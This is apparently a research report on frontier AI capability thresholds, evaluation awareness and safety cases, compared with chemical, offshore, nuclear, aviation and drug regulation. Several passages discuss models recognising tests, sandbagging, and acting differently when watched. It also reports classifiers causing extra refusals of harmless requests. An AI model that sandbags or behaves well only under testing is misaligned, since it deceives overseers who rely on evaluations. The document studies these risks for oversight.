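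The figure is alarming, but it shows only that the model considered that it might be in a test, not that it concluded it was in one or behaved better because of it. How worrying the figure is also depends on how often the same suspicion arises during ordinary work. If it also arose in 96% of real jobs, it would not help the model tell tests from reality, and the model's behaviour in tests might be fairly typical. If it arose in only 5% of them, the model could behave well almost exclusively when somebody was checking.

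In a November 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes*, researchers used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment and 36 capability evaluations. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but says its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and may miss cases where models recognise a test.

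Evaluation awareness weakens safety assurance more than it weakens capability thresholds. If a model knows it is in a hacking test and tries as hard as it can, testers still learn how well it hacks. They underestimate its ability only if it also holds back, which is called sandbagging. But recognising a test makes sandbagging possible, so a developer that finds strong evaluation awareness has less reason to trust a low score. The developer could train the model on correct demonstrations and then test it again.

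### A disputed crossing

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the best example of experts disagreeing about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company's policy gives it extra duties when a model could dramatically accelerate AI development. A 2025 version defined this as compressing two years of progress, at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, into one year. It measured progress in effective computation, or training computation adjusted for better methods.

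Anthropic first relied on tests of research tasks, but its models soon passed most of them. In November 2025, Hjalmar Wijk noted in a thread reposted on LessWrong that all of these tests were close to saturation for Claude Opus 4.5. He thought Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon, although he suspected that its staff were overestimating how much the model helped them.

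Anthropic then relied more on surveys of its staff. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 Risk Report and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. The survey was small and its questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. By August, Anthropic believed that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating.

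In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much AI had increased researchers' output at Anthropic, using the amount of code its staff produced. The company had reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa used a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on both coding and other work. In the simplest case, people divide their time as they did before, and their total output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of the share of time they spend coding. Output doubles if they spend a third of their time coding, because 8^(1/3) = 2, and rises by a factor of about 1.7 if they spend a quarter. Kwa concluded that the true multiplier was plausibly above 2, but the calculation assumes that eight times as much code is worth eight times as much.

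METR then spent 11 weeks conducting a review inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, drew on about 15 interviews and on confidential data, including test scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's index of test scores 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration.

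Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic would then have reached a threshold defined as a doubling of progress, but not quite one defined as a doubling caused by AI. Neither conclusion is secure, because the range for total acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3, and the range for AI's share from roughly 1.2 to 2.6.

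Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the study with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic did not concede this. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised a separate report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

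Both sides could defend their position. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and that growth may have been unusually slow during the comparison period. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that staff who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little effort and individual speed differs from the company's overall speed. Members of METR's team also disagreed with one another, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

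Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether a finding depended on it, but little more. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator who has to decide whether the duties apply.

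### How early must the alarm sound?

A test gives a lower bound on a model's ability and soon goes out of date, so a developer should act before the measured ability reaches the threshold. How early depends on how fast ability grows, how often the developer tests, and how much ability the tests may miss.

Let *M* be the measured ability and *T* the threshold. Better elicitation could reveal an ability *e* times higher than the measurement. Ability doubles every *d* months, and the next test is *t* months away. Just before that test, the true ability could be *M* × *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*). To keep this below *T*, the alarm must sound when the measured ability reaches this fraction of the threshold:

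*M*/*T* = 1 / (*e* × 2^(*t*/*d*))

If ability doubles every four months and tests are run every six months, ability can grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.83, between tests. If elicitation could add another factor of 1.5, the combined factor is about 4.24. The alarm must therefore be set at 1/4.24, or about 24%, of the threshold, which is about 24 hours for a threshold of 100 hours on METR's scale.

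| Ability doubles every | Months between tests | Possible gain from elicitation | Alarm sounds at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 1.5 times | 24% |
| 7 months | 6 | 1.5 times | 37% |
| 3.6 months | 6 | 1.5 times | 21% |
| 2 months | 6 | 1.5 times | 8% |
| 4 months | 3 | 1.5 times | 40% |
| 4 months | 1 | 1.5 times | 56% |
| 4 months | 6 | none | 35% |
| 4 months | 6 | 3 times | 12% |

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of roughly seven months for the period from 2019 to early 2025, and the latest figure that Faisal reports is 3.6 months. Testing more often is the easiest way to allow a later alarm, but even monthly tests require a large margin. If the developer also needs three months after the alarm to build its safeguards, it should add those to the six months between tests, and the alarm then has to sound at 14% of the threshold.

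The margin is too small if growth speeds up after it is set. Suppose the alarm is at 24% and a model scores just below it. If the doubling time then falls from four months to two, the model's true ability could be 2.8 times the threshold by the next test. METR's findings about Anthropic make this a realistic worry for abilities that improve as AI research gets faster. Progress also jumps when developers release new models. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the estimated time horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Developers should therefore test every significantly stronger model before their staff use it, as well as testing on fixed dates.

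The formula also assumes that the measurement has no error beyond weak elicitation. With a threshold of 100 hours and an alarm at 24 hours, Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours would not set off the alarm, but the upper end of its interval, 66 hours, would. At the lower end, 5 hours, the alarm would be about nine months away if ability doubled every four months. A cautious rule would use the upper end, which would give developers a reason to pay for tests that narrow the interval.

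This calculation works only for abilities that can be measured on a scale where 24% has a meaning, such as hours of work. Nobody can say what 24% of the ability to guide a novice through making a virus would be. For thresholds like that, the alarm has to be an easier task that models usually master first. The size of the margin then depends on how long models have taken to get from the easier task to the harder one, and there is very little data on that.

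### When nobody can rule it out

Given this uncertainty, a developer can treat a threshold as crossed once it can no longer show that its model is below it. Anthropic did so on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model, but could not do so for Opus 4.

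One piece of evidence was a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet, according to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Anthropic considered this result close enough to its level of concern to act. It released Opus 4 with programs that block dangerous answers about such weapons and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, under its ordinary safeguards.

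The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues started the following month and found no significant benefit to novices on the core tasks. Anthropic's precautions may have been unnecessary, though the trial was too small to establish that. The decision was still reasonable, because Anthropic had to make it before anyone had run the trial, and the precautions were a small burden compared with the harm they were meant to prevent.

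*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an earlier version of the blocking programs made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, or about 3,800 per million, and use 23.7% more computation. The programs on Opus 4 covered a narrower subject, so most users would never have noticed them, but the unnecessary refusals would have fallen mainly on people with legitimate questions about biology and chemistry.

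A false alarm is worth risking when the expected harm from failing to act exceeds the expected loss from acting unnecessarily. Let *r* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *c* the loss from acting if it has not, and *H* the expected harm from failing to act if it has. Acting is better when *rH* > (1 − *r*)*c*, or equivalently when *r* > *c*/(*c* + *H*). If adding safeguards causes a loss of 1 and would prevent an expected harm of 99, the developer should add them once the probability exceeds 1%. If halting the model causes a loss of 50 and would prevent the same harm, the probability has to exceed about 34%.

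"Cannot be ruled out" is a sensible standard for adding safeguards like Anthropic's, but a poor one for stopping a model altogether. Taken literally, it is also impossible to satisfy, because no test can reduce the probability that a model has crossed the threshold to zero. A rule would have to specify how much doubt counts.

An early alarm is a milder kind of false alarm. Suppose the alarm is set at 24% of the threshold, capability doubles every four months, and the developer tests every six months. If its tests miss nothing, the developer would add safeguards between about two and eight months before its model reached the threshold. This is a minor burden if the safeguards only slow down a few biologists. But if the rule stops all internal use, the developer could lose most of a year's work, and it would have a strong incentive to argue for a smaller margin.

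False alarms also become more common as tests saturate. Once models pass every practical test for an ability, the developer can't rule out that a new model has crossed the threshold, even one that is still well below it. The threshold then no longer separates dangerous models from the rest, and the developer has to show that its safeguards would be good enough if the model did have the ability.

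## How do other safety-critical industries require proof of safety?

Companies in several other industries already have to show that a dangerous plant or product is safe enough before they may use or sell it. The table compares five sets of rules.

| Industry | What triggers the duty | What the company must show | Numerical target | Who decides | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (EU and Britain) | Holding a set quantity, such as 25 tonnes of chlorine | That it has taken "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents | None in the rules; British officials use guidelines on the risk of death | A national authority | Toulouse, 2001: about 30 deaths |
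| Offshore oil (Britain) | Operating any installation | That it has identified every major hazard and controls the risks | The same British guidelines | A national authority, which must accept the safety case | Piper Alpha, 1988: 167 deaths, under earlier rules |
| Nuclear power | Building or running a reactor | That the plant is safe enough at each stage | United States: core damage less than once in 10,000 years per reactor. Britain: at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for any member of the public | A nuclear regulator | Fukushima, 2011: three meltdowns |
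| Aviation | A new aircraft type or a major design change | Compliance with detailed standards | About 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | An aviation regulator, which delegates much of the work to manufacturers | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19: 346 deaths |
| Medicines (United States) | Testing a new drug on people, then selling it | Safety, and "substantial evidence" that the drug works | None; benefits must outweigh risks | The Food and Drug Administration | Vioxx, 1999–2004: tens of thousands of cases of heart disease |

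### Chemicals: a threshold in tonnes

Europe's Seveso rules, named after an Italian town that a factory contaminated with dioxin in 1976, cover chemical sites that hold at least a set quantity of a dangerous substance. Britain's version, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH), requires an operator with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine to notify the authorities and keep a written policy for preventing major accidents. An operator with at least 25 tonnes must also write a safety report.

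The COMAH regulations require the operator to demonstrate in its safety report that it has identified the major accidents that could happen and taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit the damage. The report must also show that the plant's design and maintenance are safe and reliable enough, and that the operator has an emergency plan. The operator may not build a new site, start running it, or make a change that alters its stock of dangerous substances until the authority has sent its conclusions on the report. The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when people learn something new about the hazards.

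A threshold in tonnes is much easier to check than a threshold in capabilities, but tonnage is still a proxy for danger. The COMAH list includes ammonium nitrate four times, with upper thresholds from 50 to 10,000 tonnes, because some forms of it explode much more readily than others. The lowest threshold covers material that does not meet the manufacturer's specifications. European legislators added that category after about 300 tonnes of such material exploded in a warehouse at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse in 2001, killing about 30 people. The factory already came under the Seveso rules, but its safety studies had not treated an explosion in that warehouse as a serious possibility.

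The European Commission counted 11,776 sites under the rules in 2018, and fewer than 25 major accidents a year between 2005 and 2015. That is about one accident a year for every 470 sites. The number of accidents stayed roughly stable while the number of sites grew, and the Commission gives the rules much of the credit. But it had no similar unregulated sites for comparison, so better equipment might explain some of this result. Enforcement was also uneven. More than 200 of the sites with the largest stocks lacked the emergency plan the law required for the surrounding area, and most countries did not shut down a single site between 2015 and 2018.

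### Offshore oil: Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded. According to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*, three more explosions followed as the pipelines from neighbouring platforms ruptured. Within two hours 167 people were dead; 61 survived.

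Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, blamed poor safety management. Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead* quotes his list of shortcomings, which included poor training and the lack of a shift handover procedure. Staff often ignored the permit system that should have kept equipment under repair out of use. The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. It moved enforcement from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

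It also changed what companies had to do. Inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed technical rules, so a platform could comply even if nobody had studied how a fire might spread through it. Since the 1990s, each operator has had to write a safety case for its own installation, in which it identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluates the risks, and shows that its equipment and management can control them. The operator of a new production platform must submit the case at least six months before operations begin, and may not start until the authority has accepted it.

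An independent verifier also examines safety-critical equipment, and the operator must record any reservations the verifier has. But the operator selects the verifier, so the verifier may be lenient, a risk Anthropic also acknowledges in its proposal for AI evaluators. Drilling Contractor (2018) reported that Australia, New Zealand and every EU country with offshore oil and gas had adopted safety cases based on the British model.

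### Nuclear power and tolerable risk

Nuclear regulators approve a plant in stages. In Britain, the regulator can set hold points, such as the first loading of fuel, that the operator may not pass without the regulator's consent. In the United States, a company traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Operators then raise the power gradually. At a few per cent of full power, a new reactor contains far less radioactive material than it will later, so engineers can compare its behaviour with their predictions while a mistake would do limited damage.

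The American regulator adopted safety goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. If their yearly risk of dying in an accident is 1 in 2,000, the plant should add at most 1 in 2 million. A similar goal applies to cancer. Because nobody can observe risks this small, the regulator also uses the limit on core damage, which engineers can estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies.

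Britain's limits began with a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Its inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on what risks were tolerable. The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which the regulator revised in 1992. To tolerate a risk, in HSE's sense, is to live with it for the sake of some benefit while trying to reduce it further. An acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take more or less as it is. The revised document gives four levels for the yearly risk of death to one person:

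- 1 in 1,000 is the most that a worker should have to tolerate;
- 1 in 10,000 is the most for a member of the public near any large industrial plant;
- 1 in 100,000 is the benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station;
- 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, so further spending on safety would usually be unreasonable.

HSE took these figures from risks that people already ran. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the highest that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and 1 in 10,000 was the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* adds that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at one industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit came from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk from chemical and oil installations just tolerable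 after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

The worst nuclear accidents have exceeded what the plants' owners planned for. In 2008, the company that ran the Fukushima plant in Japan calculated that a tsunami there could be more than 15 metres high, but it had prepared the plant for only about 6 metres. It commissioned further study instead of building higher defences. In March 2011, a wave of about 14 metres flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" in Japanese nuclear governance, in which people followed formal procedures but avoided uncomfortable facts.

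Five large power reactors, including one at Three Mile Island and one at Chernobyl, have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American target, though most of these reactors were designed before the target was set. The comparison is possible only because hundreds of broadly similar reactors have run for decades.

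### ALARP in practice

HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the pressure to improve comes from a separate duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

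HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, turns this into two questions for the operator of a chemical site, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator starts from good practice in its industry and lists the further measures it could take. It must adopt each reasonable measure unless it can show the cost is grossly disproportionate.

Suppose a site has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 20 people, and a new valve would halve that chance. Over 25 years, the valve would prevent an expected 0.025 deaths. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is about £41,000. If the valve costs £300,000, it would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. But the guidance mentions a suggestion that a cost might have to reach ten times the benefit before it counts as grossly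 disproportionate. The operator would then have to fit the valve, because it costs only about seven times the benefit, but would not have to if the factor were three.

The guidance does not specify which factor to use, except that it should be higher when the risk is closer to the intolerable level. ALARP therefore leaves inspectors and companies much to disagree about. Its advantage over a fixed limit is that a company can't stop improving safety once it has met the limit.

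### Aviation: one in a billion

The maker of a new type of airliner needs a type certificate from a regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The maker and the regulator agree on which standards apply, and the maker then uses analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show that the aircraft meets them. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that fault is.

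Regulators derived this figure from a historical accident rate. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. For new aircraft to do no worse, all their systems together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

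Engineers estimate such small probabilities from the known failure rates of parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This method greatly underestimates the probability if one cause, such as ice, can disable both sensors.

The method doesn't work for software, which does not wear out and fails only in situations its programmers handled incorrectly. The FAA instead accepts evidence about how a company developed the software. Under the DO-178C standard, developers document their work throughout the software's life and trace each part of the code to a stated requirement. Kierans and colleagues recommend this standard as a model for transparency in AI. AI developers could document their work this way, but they could not do most of the tracing, because nobody can match an individual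 weight in a neural network to a requirement.

### How the 737 MAX passed

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft carried two.

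In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a mistaken MCAS activation within a few seconds. It therefore rated such a malfunction as less than catastrophic, so neither the one-in-a-billion target nor the ban on single faults applied. Yet in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA staff responsible for the aircraft did not know about the change. Airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

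American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and the FAA delegated most of the work on the 737 MAX, eventually including MCAS. In 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions reviewed the certification and found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

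On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS, automated flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight from Jakarta until it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in much the same way, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

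If 400 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure that meets the target of once in a billion hours should occur about once every 800 years. The 737 MAX had two such failures in less than five months. A stricter target would not have helped, because Boeing classified the hazard in a way that exempted it from the target. Under an AI rule, a developer that wrongly judged its model to be below the capability threshold would likewise escape the duty to prove it safe. In 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of the certification work it delegates to manufacturers, but kept delegation, partly because manufacturers employ far more of the relevant experts than the FAA does. An AI regulator would also have far fewer experts than the developers it regulates.

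### Medicines: trials and the harm from delay

In 1937, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, but the drug could go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete. Each time, the company had to resubmit it, which restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide.

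A 1962 law removed the automatic approval, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The law also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The United States had avoided most of the thalidomide disaster because one official kept finding reasons to delay approval. Under the new law, reviewers no longer had to do this to keep a drug off the market.

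Companies usually test a drug on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on up to several hundred patients, and finally on several hundred to several thousand. Each phase exposes more people only after the previous one has given some evidence of safety. The FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits instead of setting a numerical limit on risk, so it may approve a cancer treatment with side effects that it would never accept in a headache pill.

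Even large trials can miss a harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Critics of the FDA argue that delaying new drugs also kills people. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably improving their quality. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, estimated that practolol, a heart drug used in Britain, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol caused serious eye damage in some patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The FDA's caution spared Americans that harm, but other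 drugs of the same type that did save lives also reached the United States late.

People notice patients harmed by an approved drug more easily than patients who die waiting for one, so regulators have a reason to approve drugs too slowly. In the 1980s, people with AIDS drew attention to the deaths caused by delay by protesting outside the FDA's offices. In 1992, the FDA began granting accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, provided that companies completed further trials afterwards. An AI regulator could grant limited permits on similar terms, although most of the people endangered by an AI model, unlike patients who take an experimental drug, have no choice about the risk.

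### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had escaped and touched a very hot pipe in the hot-air system. Designers had created the danger in stages. They fitted the original pipe around 1969, extended the hot-air system around 1979, and added permanent mid-air refuelling equipment around 1989.

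The Nimrod had a safety case meant to find dangers like this. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, prepared most of it, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team completed it in 2005. The case listed the compartment where the fire probably began. But it rated a fuel leak there as improbable, although Nimrods leaked fuel regularly, and it described the hot pipe as under pressure only while the engines were starting.

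BAE Systems also left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports properly. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI developer could make a similar assumption if none of its earlier models had caused a catastrophe.

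Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that even careful people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers find more problems when they try to show how the system could cause an accident. She also complains that supporters have little evidence that safety cases work.

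Leveson prefers programmes such as SUBSAFE, which the US Navy created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. SUBSAFE requires physical evidence and independent audits of the parts that keep water out and let the submarine surface. In the 48 years before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost only one since, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The record is impressive, but SUBSAFE covers a narrow and well-understood danger.

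Defenders of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a danger, but reply that it affects every kind of assessment. The computer scientist John Rushby argues that a written argument at least lets a critic see which step is weak, and that reviewers should be assigned to attack it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but change its emphasis. He proposed shorter documents called "risk cases", which the Ministry of Defence later rejected, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

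The Nimrod example supports both sides. A competent reviewer could have found the errors, which is consistent with Rushby's argument. But a regulator that relies on competent reviewers has to make sure that they read the documents and have the authority to reject them.

The best direct evidence about a whole industry comes from Britain's offshore rules. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported "a substantial reduction in risk", better management and more confident workers. Companies had spent £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on compliance. But HSE was evaluating its own rules, and it based its finding about risk on figures in a limited number of the companies' own safety cases. Aberdeen University researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies, and only nine of the companies said the rules had directly influenced their safety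 management. Most of the others mainly credited Cullen's report. Some managers also doubted the estimates of how many people might die on a platform.

Since 1992, no accident on a British platform has killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha. If such disasters would otherwise have happened about once every 20 years, there was still an 18% chance of avoiding one for the next 34 years by luck. The United States did not require safety cases for offshore rigs, so the 2010 accident on Deepwater Horizon, an American rig where 11 workers died, is little evidence of whether they work. Sceptics sometimes cite it, and The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* (2013) describes it as a repeat of old mistakes. Safety cases probably made British platforms safer, but nobody has separated their effect from that of new equipment, a new regulator and the shock of 167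 deaths.

### What carries over to AI

These industries have advantages that AI developers mostly lack:

| | The older industries | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known ways of failing | Engineers can list most of the ways a tank leaks or a sensor breaks; for medicines they often cannot | Researchers can name some, but do not understand the model well enough to list the rest |
| Operating history | Decades of use and detailed accident records | Months of use for each model, and no catastrophe to study |
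| Measurable hazard | Tonnes, temperature, radiation or dose | Abilities that tests may miss |
| Stable design | One certificate can cover thousands of nearly identical aircraft | Developers retrain models, and users give them new tools |
| Adversaries | Most accidents involve no attacker; security has separate rules | Some users search for ways around the safeguards |
| Behaviour during tests | Usually the same whether or not anyone is testing | May change if the model recognises a test |

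Much of the procedure still carries over to AI, because it doesn't depend on understanding how a neural network works. A law could require AI developers to pass hold points, review their safety cases regularly, and wait for a regulator's acceptance rather than treat silence as approval. It could also keep the regulator separate from any ministry that promotes the AI industry, as Britain did after Piper Alpha.

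Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. Most AI safety cases so far concern a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers would not rely on tests alone. They test engines against bird strikes, for example, but they also show that they made careful decisions from the first design onwards. An AI developer could do the same for its decisions about training data, rewards and security. The evidence would still be weaker than an aircraft maker's, because AI has no agreed standards for which choices are good.

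Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that AI differs more fundamentally from these industries because it could cause many kinds of harm, and nobody has case studies or accident statistics for the worst of them. A nuclear risk assessment, by contrast, covers a limited set of events that could damage the core, and a drug trial measures effects that researchers chose in advance. Karnofsky expects that mature risk management could take decades and recommends that companies adopt rough rules now and improve them quickly. Aviation also improved by learning from its failures, but it could do so because each crash left the industry and its investigators intact. If the first AI failure is a global catastrophe, companies may not get a chance to correct their rules.

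Medicines are the closest parallel in one respect, because regulators approve many drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. They can do this because a trial measures the outcome directly in people who resemble future patients. An AI developer can run a similar trial to test whether a model gives ordinary users bad medical advice. But it can't test whether a model would seize control of a data centre this way, because it would have to give the model a real opportunity to do so and accept the result.

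An AI model that recognises tests has a precedent in the car industry. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and the EU later made road tests compulsory. AI developers can similarly monitor models in ordinary use. But Volkswagen's software followed a fixed rule that engineers had written and investigators could read. An AI model can detect tests without anyone programming it to, and it may use different clues each time.

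Attackers cause a separate problem. The calculation for two aircraft sensors works because faults occur randomly and independently. If two safeguards on a model each stop 99% of dangerous requests and fail independently, one in 10,000 would get through. But an attacker who finds a wording that defeats both can use it every time and share it. The nuclear industry also deals with attackers, and Kierans and colleagues note that its operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate. But a request for help with a weapon can be harder to spot than a person climbing a fence, because it may look like a student's question.

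The number of copies also matters. HSE pointed out that society bears the risk from a whole family of reactors, not just one plant. Copies of an AI model are far more alike than any two reactors, so a flaw in one is present in all of them. Regulators could ground every 737 MAX within days, but nobody can withdraw a model from use once its weights are public.

ALARP partly carries over to AI. Feakins and colleagues observe that when the possible harm is the end of humanity, even a negligible probability appears to make the risk infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem by letting a developer stop when more precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But at HSE's figure of £1.65 million per life, eight billion lives are worth £13,200 trillion, so a measure that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth about £13 billion, before any extra factor in favour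 of safety. Almost no precaution that achieved this would be grossly disproportionate, and nobody can measure whether a precaution achieves it. HSE's two questions are more useful here than its arithmetic. A regulator can ask a developer what more it could do and why it has not done it, and can compare the answers with what other developers already do.

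## What would a safety case for a model above the threshold have to argue?

A developer whose model has crossed a capability threshold has to explain why people can still use it safely. The developer does this in a safety case, which starts with one top claim and works down to the evidence for it.

The top claim has to specify the system, its use, its setting and the level of risk that counts as safe enough. "This model is safe" is useless here because nobody could say what would refute it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. It also distinguishes development (which includes training a model and adding safeguards) from deployment (releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain tasks). An argument that covers one may not cover the other.

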